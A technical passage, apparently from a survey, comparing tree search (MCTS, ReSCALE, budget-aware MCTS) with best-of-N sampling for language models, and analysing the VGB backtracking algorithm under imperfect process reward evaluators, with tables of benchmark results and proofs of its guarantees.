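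Best-of-N improved steadily as τ rose. Tree search did worse than both other methods when τ was 0.8 or lower, but improved sharply at 0.9, where it began to overtake them. Even with a perfect evaluator (τ = 1), its lead was modest. It solved 76.2% of the Spider questions, compared with 71.0% for best-of-N. On Bird the figures were 29.3% and 27.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. In some of the failures on Bird, every early step had a score of 0 because no completion had succeeded yet, so the search had no basis for choosing among them.

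False scores affect tree search more than best-of-N because tree search takes the highest of many scores. Suppose a step is a dead end and the proposal model completes it five times. At least one of the five wrong programs gets full marks 41% of the time with τ = 0.9, and 67% of the time with τ = 0.8. The search then continues from that step. Best-of-N scores only five programs in total, so there are fewer chances for a false score to affect its result.

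The accuracy that a search needs also depends on how rare correct programs are. CodeLlama-13B solved 62% of the Spider questions and 16% of the Bird questions in a single attempt. If those are the shares of correct programs among all samples, and each wrong program has a true score of 0, the share of correct programs among those with full marks is:

| Correct programs among all samples | τ = 0.8 | τ = 0.9 |
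|---|---|---|
| 62% | 87% | 94% |
| 16% | 43% | 63% |
| 1% | 4% | 8% |

A fixed threshold of 90% therefore cannot hold for all tasks, but the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) still lists an accuracy of at least 90% as a requirement for MCTS.

### Real evaluators on the same tasks

Chen and colleagues measured the accuracy of real language models as the share of program pairs, one correct and one wrong, in which the model gave the correct program the higher score. The simulated evaluator can be measured the same way on the mathematics problems. It ranks a pair correctly with probability τ² and ties it with probability 2τ(1 − τ), so its accuracy is τ if a tie counts as half.

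Most of the models fell well short of 90%. CodeLlama-13B was right on 58% of the Spider pairs, 49% of the Bird pairs and 62% of the GSM8K pairs. GPT-4-Turbo reached 77%, 76% and 94%, but Chen and colleagues left it out of the full search because of its cost. GPT-3.5 improved from 67% to 90% on Spider and from 64% to 89% on Bird when the evaluator gave a score of 0 to any SQL program that failed to run and was also given the output of the programs that ran.

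Even so, tree search with this improved evaluator did not beat best-of-N by a significant margin:

| Evaluator that sees program output | Collection | Best-of-N | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Spider | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Bird | 22.3% | 22.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 47.6% | 51.0% |
| Fine-tuned CodeLlama-13B | Spider | 70.3% | 67.5% |
| Fine-tuned CodeLlama-13B | Bird | 23.7% | 21.7% |

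The GSM8K result for tree search comes from only 100 of the 500 problems, because the search was so slow.

Tree search still did not pull ahead on Spider, even though GPT-3.5 had reached the 90% mark there. One likely reason is that the test pairs came from a fixed set of programs, while a search keeps producing new ones and favors those the evaluator overrates. Another is that the simulated evaluator made a new random error each time, while a real one also makes systematic errors, which more samples do not correct.

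Chen and colleagues also examined the questions that best-of-N got right and tree search got wrong. With the strongest evaluators, there were 28 such questions on Spider, 24 on Bird and 9 on GSM8K. The evaluator had scored a wrong program above a correct one in 17, 12 and 6 of these, respectively. In the rest, the search had stopped before it found a correct program.

Tree search was also at least 10 to 20 times slower in the simulations, mainly because it completes a program from every new step. With real evaluators, it took 263 to 405 seconds per Bird question, while best-of-N took 16 to 24. Both methods were given five samples per call but not equal computing time, and best-of-N could have drawn many more attempts in the time tree search took.

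### Scores for unfinished solutions

The evaluator in that experiment scored only complete programs. A process reward model also scores unfinished solutions, which would let a search avoid the slow completions. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) tested one on 23 sets of mathematics problems, from school arithmetic to olympiad questions. The proposal model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and the evaluator was the process reward model released for it.

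| Method | Mean accuracy | Tokens generated (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8, by the score of the last step | 72.7% | 82 |
| Beam search, keeping four partial solutions | 71.9% | 210 |
| Most common answer among eight | 71.4% | 82 |
| MCTS | 71.2% | 894 |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% | 652 |

For 79.8% of problems, at least one of best-of-8's eight samples was correct. A perfect evaluator would therefore have raised best-of-8's accuracy by seven points without any search.

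MCTS used 11 times as many tokens as best-of-8, enough for about 87 independent attempts, and had no significant advantage or disadvantage. Its average was pulled down by MMLU_STEM, a collection of science and mathematics questions, where it scored 31.7% and best-of-8 scored 74.0%. Cinquin and colleagues do not explain this gap. Without that collection, MCTS averages 73.0% and best-of-8 averages 72.6%. On the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, MCTS solved 15 and best-of-8 solved 9. This would fit the idea that search helps most on hard problems, but the numbers are small.

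Greedy best-first search always expands the highest-scoring partial solution anywhere in the tree. It reached a final answer only 53% of the time, which accounts for most of its low accuracy. Each additional step is another chance for the evaluator to flag an error, so scores probably tend to fall as a solution gets longer, and the search keeps returning to shorter ones. Cinquin and colleagues also tried a version intended to favor deeper states, which finished 57% of the time. But the printed formula multiplies the score by the maximum depth minus the current depth, which gives more weight to shallow states.

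Cinquin and colleagues tested how reliable the scores were by correlating the score of each partial solution with whether the final answer was correct (1) or incorrect (0). The correlation was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. They took the lower correlation at earlier steps as a sign that the evaluator cannot identify which early steps lead to success.

Even a perfect evaluator would show part of this decline. Suppose half of the early states have a 0.6 chance of success and the other half 0.8. An evaluator that estimated these probabilities exactly would have a correlation of only 0.22 with the final results, because the results still depend mostly on chance. At the end of a solution, the result is already determined, so a perfect evaluator would have a correlation of 1. The correlation of 0.5 near the end is therefore clearer evidence of evaluator error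 than the correlation for early states.

Other results support the conclusion that early scores are unreliable. If the scores ranked next steps correctly, sampling more steps and taking the best one should improve accuracy, but raising the number of samples from 6 to 20 changed it from 71.6% to 71.2%. Cinquin and colleagues also designed a method that stops sampling when the expected improvement in score falls below a set threshold. It did no better, reaching 70.5% and 71.4% with two threshold schedules. MCTS avoided the problem by completing each solution and using only the final scores, and it had the best average rank among the tree searches.

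The evaluator was also less reliable on problems unlike its training data. For final steps, the correlation was 0.71 on MATH, one of the two collections used for training, but only 0.14 on CARP_EN, another test collection. Cinquin and colleagues tested a single pair of models, so other process reward models may do better.

### A search that got worse with a larger budget

An imperfect evaluator alone does not explain why accuracy falls as a search continues. Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues reported such a decline in *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* and named their revised search ReSCALE. They fine-tuned the 2023 model Llama2-7B on each task. They trained the evaluator on up to 51 sampled solutions per training problem, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Each search action was one line of text. ReSCALE and the search it revised used the same proposal model and evaluator.

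| Task | Tokens per problem | AlphaZero-style search | ReSCALE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 500–2,000 | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| GSM8K | 6,000–8,000 | 56.7% | 57.9% |
| GSM8K | 16,000–18,000 | 53.6% | 58.4% |
| Game of 24 | 200–2,000 | 74.4% | 71.6% |
| Game of 24 | 2,000–4,000 | 84.3% | 83.4% |
| Game of 24 | 4,000–6,000 | 82.9% | 85.3% |

These figures are averages over several settings of width, depth and number of simulations. ReSCALE was slightly behind at the smallest budget, so it helps only when the budget is large enough to divide.

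The researchers examined search trees that had led AlphaZero-style search to wrong answers. In these trees, the search had spent most of its simulations on a few actions, hardly tested the others, and then favored the most visited action when choosing. More simulations made the imbalance worse. The researchers compare the decline to lookahead pathology, but the mechanism they describe does not require an opponent.

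### Gumbel sampling

ReSCALE adapts a version of AlphaZero's search that Ivo Danihelka and colleagues published in 2022. The first change affects how the search picks candidates at the root.

1. Sample several possible next lines from the proposal model, and rescale their probabilities p(a) to add up to 1.
2. For each candidate a, draw a random number u between 0 and 1 and compute the *Gumbel noise* g(a) = −ln(−ln u).
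3. Keep the M candidates with the highest g(a) + ln p(a).

Suppose three candidates have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and noise values of 0.2, 1.5 and 0.4. Adding the noise to the natural log of each probability gives −0.31, 0.30 and −1.90, so with M = 2 the search keeps the second and first candidates.

The candidate with the highest sum is an exact random draw from p. The probability that candidate a's sum stays below x is $e^{-p(a)e^{-x}}$, and the probability that all the others stay below x is $e^{-(1-p(a))e^{-x}}$. The probability that a comes first is therefore

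$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} p(a)\,e^{-x}\,e^{-p(a)e^{-x}}\,e^{-(1-p(a))e^{-x}}\,dx \;=\; p(a).$$

The M highest sums give M draws without repetition, so the search never uses two places on the same candidate.

After some simulations, the search adds a term for the estimated value v(a) and ranks the candidates by

$$g(a)+\ln p(a)+\sigma(v(a)),\qquad \sigma(v)=(50+N_{\max})\,v,$$

where $N_{\max}$ is the number of simulations that the most visited candidate has received. If the two remaining candidates in the example have values of 0.55 for the first and 0.50 for the second after one simulation each, their totals are 27.7 and 25.8, and the first wins. The evaluator has far more influence on this ranking than the noise or the proposal model. A difference of 0.1 in value outweighs a ratio of more than 100 to 1 in probability.

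This ranking guarantees *policy improvement*, which means that if the values are correct, the action the search picks is worth at least as much on average as a random draw from p. Let A be the search's choice and B the candidate with the highest g + ln p, which is a random draw from p.

1. The search prefers A to B, so A's total is at least as high as B's.
2. B has the highest g + ln p, so A cannot owe its higher total to that part.
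3. A must therefore have at least as high a σ(v). Since σ rises with v, A's value is at least as high as B's.

*When Diffusion Breaks Constraints* (2025) gives the guarantee as an inequality,

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{search}}[q(a)]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}[q(a)],$$

where q(a) is the true value of action a. *Unitary Synthesis of Clifford+T Circuits with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states the condition that the estimated values at the root must be accurate. If they are off by up to ε, the search can do worse than a random draw by up to 2ε, the same limit as for any choice based on such estimates.

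*Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) notes that AlphaZero's original search does not guarantee improvement when the number of simulations is small. Gumbel search has a guarantee, but only relative to a single draw from p at one step, and best-of-N already does much better than a single attempt. The guarantee also does not ensure that a larger budget will help. In ReSCALE, p is not quite the proposal model's own distribution, because the candidates are sampled from that model and the rescaled probabilities favor its likely choices a second time.

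### Sequential Halving

The second change is that ReSCALE divides the simulations among the candidates by Sequential Halving, which Zohar Karnin, Tomer Koren and Oren Somekh introduced in 2013. Each round divides its simulations equally among the remaining candidates, then eliminates half of those candidates. With eight candidates and 24 simulations, the rounds are as follows.

| Round | Candidates | Simulations for each | Total |
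|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

The search selects the candidate that survives the third round. That candidate and the runner-up have each received seven simulations. Under PUCT, a candidate with a good early score could have received nearly all 24.

The method aims at low simple regret, and *Planning in Branch-and-Bound* (2025) uses it at the root for that reason. For M options whose payoffs are independent draws between 0 and 1, Karnin and colleagues proved that with a budget of N plays, the probability of ending up with a wrong option is at most

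$$3\log_2 M\;\exp\left(-\frac{N}{8H\log_2 M}\right),\qquad H=\max_{i\ge 2}\frac{i}{\Delta_i^2},$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the gap between the best option and the i-th best.

The bound falls exponentially with the budget, whereas the bound for UCT falls like a small power of 1/n. With 24 simulations and eight options with gaps of 0.2, it is about 9, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. It takes about 25,000 simulations to reduce the bound to 5%, and another 11,000 to reduce it to 0.5%. Like the theorem on UCB1, this theorem does not cover the dependent payoffs in a tree.

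Policy improvement still holds with Sequential Halving. If the search drops B in an early round, every remaining candidate has a higher total than B and so, by the same three steps, at least as high a value. When the values are inaccurate, however, Sequential Halving has the same weakness as pruning, because the first round keeps four of the eight candidates based on a single simulation of each.

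Below the root, ReSCALE replaces halving with a target share of visits for each action, which it computes from probabilities and values. It then picks the action whose share of visits is furthest below its target. It estimates the value of an unvisited action from the evaluator's score and the average value of the visited alternatives.

### Selection rule or evaluator?

ReSCALE improved accuracy at the large GSM8K budget by 4.8 points without changing either model, so the selection rule caused at least part of the problem. An ablation that removed one component at a time supports this. With 50 simulations, the full method reached 60.1% on GSM8K. Replacing Sequential Halving with PUCT at the root lowered accuracy by 4.7 points, and removing the Gumbel noise lowered it by 1.7. The researchers did not separately test the changes below the root.

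Errors in the evaluator probably contributed as well, since concentrating on the highest-scoring action would have done little harm if the values had been accurate. PUCT turns an early scoring error into a lasting imbalance in visits. Sequential Halving limits the effect of such an error by making the search test several competing actions equally before it commits to one, but it does not correct the error.

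Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*, found another fault in the selection rule. Different wordings of the same idea, which raise the bound for Levin tree search, also mislead UCT because each has its own visit count. In one of their examples, a search that had visited a derivation eight times gave a reworded copy of it the same bonus as a new approach, because the copy and the new approach had one visit each. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* (2026) also found that continuations from the same state are often redundant in meaning, including in MCTS and with the larger Qwen3-32B.

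Zhang and colleagues proved that if every inferior option comes in m equivalent versions, counting visits to each version separately makes the regret of UCB1 in the long run m times what it would be with a shared count. They proved a similar result for trees. To share counts in practice, they trained a small network to predict random strings of +1 and −1 from the model's internal representation of a branch. The strings are different on every visit, so the best prediction after n visits is their average, whose mean square is about 1/n. Similar branches have similar representations, so the network treats a reworded branch as partly explored.

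With the proposal model held fixed, this change in counting raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 3.8 points for Qwen2.5-7B and by 2.7 for Qwen3-4B. Both models had been trained with the new search, which may have favored that search in the comparison. The theorem also assumes that all versions of an option have the same expected reward. But the network may barely distinguish a correct derivation from a copy with an arithmetic slip, in which case visits to the incorrect copy would reduce the correct derivation's bonus.

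These selection rules can improve what the search explores, but the search still relies on the evaluator to recognize a correct answer once it has found one. In the experiment by Cinquin and colleagues, best-of-8 lost seven points because the evaluator passed over correct answers among the eight samples, and better exploration would not recover those problems from the same samples. In the error analysis by Chen and colleagues, the evaluator accounted for at least half of the failures on each collection.

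### Comparisons at equal compute

In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, best-of-32 with the same evaluator reached 53.4% on GSM8K with 3,500 tokens and 54.1% on the Game of 24 with 2,500. AlphaZero-style search reached 56.0% and 74.4% with fewer tokens. Tree search had a real advantage here, but on tasks for which the researchers had trained both the proposal model and the evaluator. On GSM8K, the large ReSCALE budget was about five times that of best-of-32, so comparing those two results is not fair.

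*Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs* (Miyamoto, Oba and Okazaki, 2026) compares methods under equal budgets of 10,000, 20,000 or 30,000 output tokens per problem. Repeated sampling, a form of best-of-N, generated as many complete solutions as the budget allowed and kept the highest-scoring one. All methods used the same process reward model. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three budgets.

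| Test | Proposal model | Repeated sampling | Plain MCTS | Budget-aware MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, hardest level | Llama 3.1 8B | 42.7% | 39.0% | 43.4% |
| MATH500, hardest level | Qwen2.5 7B | 66.6% | 64.5% | 69.1% |
| MATH500, hardest level | Qwen3 32B | 76.5% | 75.8% | 79.8% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B | 4.8% | 6.7% | 8.7% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | Qwen2.5 7B | 16.7% | 16.3% | 17.6% |
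| AIME 2024 and 2025 | Qwen3 32B | 28.5% | 27.8% | 31.1% |

Plain MCTS usually scored slightly below repeated sampling, but for Qwen3-32B on MATH500 it overtook sampling as the token budget grew. With 10,000 tokens, MCTS scored 70.4% and sampling scored 76.6%. With 30,000 tokens, MCTS scored 79.1%, while sampling had not improved.

Budget-aware MCTS had the best result in all six rows. As it spends its token budget, it reduces the exploration bonus in proportion to the budget remaining, increases a bonus for depth, and becomes less likely to open new branches. Plain MCTS can keep opening branches near the root until it runs out of tokens, leaving its best path without a finished answer.

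These leads are small. On the 60 AIME problems, the lead over repeated sampling with Qwen3-32B is between one and two problems. The leads are also measured on a budget that counts the tokens for new steps but not the evaluator's computation. The reward model's scores were nearly all close to 0 or 1, so they could be used to rule out poor steps but hardly to rank the others.

A better evaluator made a large difference in a further test on 120 physics questions. Miyamoto and colleagues had no reward model for partial physics solutions, so they completed each partial solution five times and scored it by the share of completions that matched the known answer. With Qwen3-32B, plain MCTS averaged 32.6% and repeated sampling 24.0%. An agent facing a new question could not use this evaluator, because it would have no known answer to match. The token budget also excludes the five completions per step.

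Mahila and Maurya (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Budgets*, compared an MCTS-based search with one that merges partial solutions of similar meaning, using Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and budgets of 3,000 to 10,000 tokens. The merging search reached answers efficiently, but it discarded so many branches that it sometimes ran out of them with much of its budget unused. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports an earlier analysis by Huang and colleagues showing that a larger N does not necessarily improve the results of best-of-N.

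### Reasoning models and newer evaluators

CodeLlama-13B, Llama2-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B are small and several generations old, so their accuracy figures are a poor guide to current systems. The comparison by Miyamoto and colleagues is more recent, but they switched off Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode because writing a long chain of thought before answering would have used up much of the token budget. It is therefore still unclear whether MCTS with a learned evaluator would beat best-of-N for a model that reasons at length.

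In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) tested reasoning models on AIME and graduate-level science questions using beam search, which keeps the N best partial answers at each step. Accuracy dropped sharply for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B when N rose above 2, and stayed flat or declined for GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B. The search ranked partial answers by the model's own probabilities, so the results are evidence against searching for the most probable text but do not test a learned evaluator.

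Reasoning models may also have less need for external search, because they already consider alternatives in their chain of thought. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reconstructed trees of moves from what such models wrote while playing a game. Models with larger trees tended to win more often. With the same weights, GPT-OSS-120B searched more and won more at the higher of two levels of reasoning effort. A fair test of tree search for these models would have to compare it with letting the model think longer.

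Evaluators have improved considerably since 2024. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) used a language model to choose the best of several sampled actions at each step of an agent's task. On TauBench, which simulates customer service, the success rate rose from 48.7% with one sample per step to 55.7% with nine. Using the same approach to choose among complete solutions (best-of-N) raised accuracy on AIME from 71.5% to 90.0%. Better evaluators therefore help both stepwise selection and best-of-N, so they do not by themselves favor tree search.

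An evaluator that decides when to stop needs to be especially strict about what it accepts. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system built from NVIDIA's Nemotron models that searches for olympiad proofs in ordinary mathematical language. If the evaluator rejects a correct proof, the search can still find another, but if it accepts a wrong one, the search ends. The system therefore accepts a proof only if two versions of the model judge it eight times each and find it correct every time. In a test run, it accepted 25 proofs, 23 of them correct. The two wrong proofs had also received all 16 votes, so no stricter voting rule for the same panel could have separated them from the correct ones.

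## VGB: backtracking with an imperfect evaluator

A search can pick steps at random, in proportion to their scores, and sometimes erase the last step, instead of keeping the highest-scoring candidates, which are often overrated. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) analyzed such an algorithm, VGB, in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*. If every score is within a constant factor of the true value, the number of moves VGB needs grows only polynomially with the length of the answer.

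### A target distribution instead of a best answer

Suppose the proposal model writes an answer y in H steps, each a token or a block of text, and let π(y) be the probability of the whole answer. With r(y) for the reward, VGB aims to draw answers from the distribution

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi(y)\,r(y)}{\sum_{y'}\pi(y')\,r(y')}.$$

If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, this is the distribution of the model's correct answers, with their relative frequencies unchanged. Repeated sampling with a checker draws from exactly this distribution, but it is slow if the model rarely succeeds.

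A search can be much faster if it knows $V(y_{1:h})$, the value of the first h steps of an answer when the proposal model writes the rest. This is the model's own chance of success, not the best achievable result that Guo and colleagues used in their bound. Step-by-step sampling picks each next step with a probability proportional to the model's probability times the value after that step. Since the value of a partial answer is the average of the values one step later, that probability is

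$$\pi(y_h\mid y_{1:h-1})\,\frac{V(y_{1:h})}{V(y_{1:h-1})}.$$

Multiplying these probabilities over a whole answer y cancels the intermediate values and leaves π(y)r(y)/V(∅), where V(∅) is the value of the empty answer. This equals π*(y), so with exact values, a single pass samples exactly from π*.

### How small errors grow with length

The cancellation fails when the scores are slightly wrong. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example in which the model writes $H$ letters, each $a$, $b$ or $c$ with equal probability, and an answer is correct if it contains no $c$. A partial answer of $h$ letters without a $c$ has value $(2/3)^{H-h}$. Suppose the evaluator is exact except that it overrates every partial answer ending in $a$ by a factor of $1+ε$. Step-by-step sampling then picks $a$ with probability $(1+ε)/(2+ε)$ instead of $1/2$.

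Over H steps, the expected number of a's rises by about εH/4. The standard deviation is √H/2, so the shift is about ε√H/2 standard deviations. The usual measure of the resulting error is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. With ε = 0.1, this distance is 0.19 for 100 letters, 0.55 for 1,000 and 0.98 for 10,000. All the answers are still correct, since the evaluator gives a score of 0 to anything containing a c, but some correct answers become too common and others too rare.

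In the second example, the scores arrive one step late. Each step adds a 0 or a 1 with equal probability, and every 1 multiplies the answer's reward by e ≈ 2.72, so under the target distribution 73% of the digits are 1. The evaluator gives each partial answer the true value of the same answer without its last digit. These scores are always within a factor of two of the true values, but both candidates for the next digit get the same score, so step-by-step sampling picks 1 only half the time. The late score still shows whether the previous digit was a good choice, but a search that only moves forward cannot use that information.

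Errors do not accumulate in this way if the scores are *consistent*, meaning that each score equals the average of the scores one step later. If the scores are also within a factor κ of the truth, the total variation distance is provably at most $\sqrt{2\ln\kappa}$ at any length, whereas the general bound is $H\sqrt{2\ln\kappa}$. Training an evaluator directly to predict rewards does not ensure that its scores are consistent.

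### Adding and erasing steps

VGB starts with an empty answer. At each step, it leaves the answer unchanged with probability 1/2, which prevents it from alternating forever between odd and even lengths. Otherwise, it chooses among the following moves with probabilities proportional to their weights, where $\hat V$ is the evaluator's score.

- Erase the last step, with weight $\hat V(y_{1:h})$.
- Add step a, with weight $\pi(a\mid y_{1:h})\,\hat V(y_{1:h},a)$.

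VGB has nothing to erase when the answer is empty, and can only erase the last step when the answer is complete. It scores complete answers with the true reward if that is available. After a fixed number of moves, VGB returns the current answer if it is complete and otherwise starts again.

With exact scores, the weights for adding a step sum to the weight for erasing one, so VGB is equally likely to do either. If the possible next steps score worse than the current answer, erasing becomes more likely, so low scores late in an answer can lead VGB to erase an earlier mistake.

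A two-step answer illustrates the correction. Suppose the model starts with A or B with equal probability, and its second step is correct half the time after either one. Half of the correct answers then start with A. The evaluator should score both beginnings 0.5 but gives A 0.8 and B 0.4, so step-by-step sampling starts with A two thirds of the time. The table shows VGB's transition probabilities when it moves.

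| Current answer | Erase | Add a step | Long-run share of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | – | A 0.67, B 0.33 | 27.3% |
| A | 0.62 | Right step 0.38 | 29.5% |
| B | 0.44 | Right step 0.56 | 20.5% |
| A and right step | 1 | – | 11.4% |
| B and right step | 1 | – | 11.4% |

The walk enters A twice as often as B, but it also turns back from A more often, so in the long run it spends equal time at the two complete answers. The link between each partial answer v and the one before it has weight $\pi(v)\hat V(v)$, and VGB follows links with probabilities proportional to these weights. In such a walk, the long-run share of time at a position is proportional to the total weight of its links, because the walk then crosses each link equally often in both directions. A complete answer y has only one link, with weight π(y)r(y). The shares of complete answers therefore match the target distribution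 regardless of how the evaluator scores partial answers.

The correction takes time. If VGB stopped at the first complete answer it reached, that answer would start with A 58% of the time, which is better than 67% but still above 50%. Rohatgi and colleagues stopped there in their experiments to save time, and they acknowledge that this can bias the results.

### The guarantee when every score is roughly right

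The first theorem assumes that VGB knows the true reward of complete answers and that every other score satisfies

$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\le\frac{\hat V(y_{1:h})}{V(y_{1:h})}\le 1+\varepsilon.$$

After $H^2(1+\varepsilon)^4\log(1/\delta)$ moves, up to constant and further logarithmic factors, VGB holds a complete answer with probability at least $1/(8(1+\varepsilon)H)$. Given that it does, the distribution of that answer is within total variation distance $\delta$ of the target, so evaluator errors increase the number of moves needed but do not prevent VGB from getting this close to the target.

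The proof adapts Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum's 1989 analysis of a similar walk. Its main step shows that VGB's walk cannot get stuck for long below any partial answer v. With exact scores, the links on each level below v have a combined weight of at most π(v)V(v), which is also the weight of the link that leads back out. There are at most H levels, so that link has at least order 1/H of the weight below v. A standard theorem on random walks then gives a settling time of order H². Complete answers make up only one of the H levels, so VGB typically has to restart about H times.

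The total number of moves is of order H³, which grows far more slowly than an exponential, but the constants are large. Suppose the scores can be off by a factor of two, δ is 0.05 and the model has a 50% chance of taking the right step each time. With the constants in the proof, a 20-step answer takes VGB up to about 1.5 billion moves, while repeated sampling takes about 21 million steps. A 50-step answer takes VGB up to about 27 billion moves, while repeated sampling takes about 56 quadrillion steps. VGB may need far fewer moves than the bound. Rohatgi and colleagues note that making the walk linger at complete answers reduces the total to order H².

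The assumption requires the evaluator to score every dead end exactly 0. A partial answer that cannot lead to success has a value of 0, so any positive score makes the ratio unbounded. Scoring a path 0 when it can still succeed also violates the assumption, and it effectively prunes the path because VGB never enters it.

### The guarantee when scores are right on average

Trained evaluators usually make some large errors, so the second theorem limits only the average error. At every length h, it requires

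$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\frac{\hat V}{V}\right]\le 1+\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\frac{V}{\hat V}\right]\le 1+\varepsilon,$$

where the averages run over the beginnings of answers drawn from the target distribution. The true reward can be unknown. The number of moves grows like $H^5(1+\varepsilon)^6/\delta^4$, and the conclusion is weaker. Except for a set of answers with total probability at most δ under the target, VGB produces each answer y with probability at least

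$$\frac{\delta}{48H(1+\varepsilon)^2}\,\pi^*(y).$$

For 20 steps, ε = 1 and δ = 0.1, an answer may be up to 38,400 times rarer than under the target.

This theorem also has a gap for pass-or-fail rewards. Its proof requires the evaluator to score dead ends 0, but the two averages don't limit those scores because the target distribution gives dead ends zero probability. Suppose exactly one string of H bits is correct, and the evaluator gives every partial string of length h the score $2^{h-H}$. These scores are exact on the correct path, so the condition holds with ε = 0. But they are the same for every string of a given length, so they cannot guide the search. The theorem holds if every partial answer has some chance of a positive reward, or if the evaluator gives every dead end a score of 0.

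Ordinary training does not ensure even the stated condition. Developers usually train an evaluator on complete attempts by the proposal model, which makes it accurate on typical attempts. If correct answers are rare, the evaluator can be accurate on nearly all of these attempts but useless on the paths that succeed. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case where the average error over the model's attempts is exponentially small, yet no algorithm that relies on the evaluator can cover the target.

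### Two forms of coverage

The advantage over repeated sampling comes from the difference between two measures of coverage. *Sequence-level coverage* compares whole answers, and *action-level coverage* compares single steps:

$$C_{\text{seq}}=\max_y\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi(y)},\qquad C_{\text{act}}=\max_{h,\,y_{1:h}}\frac{\pi^*(y_h\mid y_{1:h-1})}{\pi(y_h\mid y_{1:h-1})}.$$

A larger $C_{\text{seq}}$ or $C_{\text{act}}$ means worse coverage. For a pass-or-fail reward, $C_{\text{seq}}$ is 1/p, where p is the model's chance of success. This is also the average number of attempts that repeated sampling needs. $C_{\text{act}}$ is the largest factor by which a single step can raise the chance of success.

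In the three-letter example, avoiding a c raises the chance of success by a factor of 1.5, so $C_{\text{act}}$ is 1.5 at any length. Over 32 steps these factors multiply to a $C_{\text{seq}}$ of about 431,000, and over 100 steps to about $4\times10^{17}$. Repeated sampling has to get every step right in the same attempt, while a search with a good evaluator can handle one step at a time. Each move of VGB takes a number of samples proportional to $C_{\text{act}}$.

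Rohatgi and colleagues proved that this requires the evaluator. In the worst case, any algorithm that uses only the rewards of complete answers needs a number of reward evaluations proportional to $C_{\text{seq}}$. But a step evaluator cannot make up for a proposal model that almost never generates a crucial step. If every solution depends on one step to which the model assigns a probability of 0.001, $C_{\text{act}}$ is about 1,000.

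### Sampling compared with maximizing

Even when the user wants only one good answer, sampling from a distribution can work better than always taking the highest score if scores measure the model's average success. This is true even if the scores are exact. Suppose an answer has 20 random bits. If the first bit is 1, the reward is always about 0.002. If it is 0, the reward is 1 when the last ten bits are all 0, and otherwise 0. The value after a first bit of 0 is therefore about 0.001, half the value after a 1. Beam search that keeps up to 512 partial answers drops every one that starts with 0, so it returns an answer with a reward of about 0.002. Samples from the target distribution start with 0 about a third of the time, and those samples all have a reward of 1.

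This failure depends on graded rewards. With a pass-or-fail reward and exact values, beam search also always succeeds, because a positive value means some continuation is correct. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that beam search does better than sampling on other tasks. The practical argument for sampling is that it gives some probability to every path with a positive score, so one wrong score does not permanently remove the right path.

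### From the target distribution to the probability of success

If a checker supplies the true pass-or-fail reward, every complete answer that VGB returns is correct. A wrong answer has a reward of 0, so the walk never completes one. This holds however bad the evaluator is. The first theorem adds a limit on how long VGB takes.

Under the weaker conditions of the second theorem, one can draw many answers from VGB and use the checker to pick a correct one. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that about F ln(1/δ) draws bring the expected reward within η + δ of the target's, where F = 48H(1+ε)²/η. The printed theorem has 1/F in place of F, but the proof supports F. For 20 steps, ε = 1 and η = δ = 0.05, a success rate of 90% takes about 230,000 draws, and each draw is a long random walk.

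Without a checker, the evaluator also has to score complete answers, and VGB then converges to the model's distribution reweighted by those scores. Let $s_1$ be the average score of the model's correct answers and $s_0$ that of its wrong ones. Even after unlimited time, VGB succeeds with probability

$$\frac{p\,s_1}{p\,s_1+(1-p)\,s_0}.$$

As with the simulated evaluator of Chen and colleagues, most of the answers returned are wrong when the model rarely succeeds. If correct answers score 0.9 on average, wrong ones score 0.1 and the model alone succeeds 1% of the time, VGB succeeds only 8% of the time. The theorems avoid this problem by assuming that the score of a complete answer is within a small factor of its true reward, which again means that a wrong answer must score exactly 0. One could favor high scores more strongly, for instance by using $e^{\hat V/\beta}$ with a small β, but this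 also favors any wrong answers that the evaluator scores highly.

When success is very rare, the intermediate scores are also hard to get right. If only one 40-bit string is correct, every partial string of up to 20 bits has a value below one in a million. An evaluator that scores all of these 0 has a tiny absolute error, but a search has to guess about 20 bits before it sees a useful score. The evaluator therefore needs to be accurate in the ratio of score to value, and few evaluators can tell a chance of one in a million from one in a billion. If someone knows the model's overall chance of success and the scores are accurate to within a fraction ε of that chance, adding that margin to every score satisfies the second theorem's condition.

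### Experiments on short sequences

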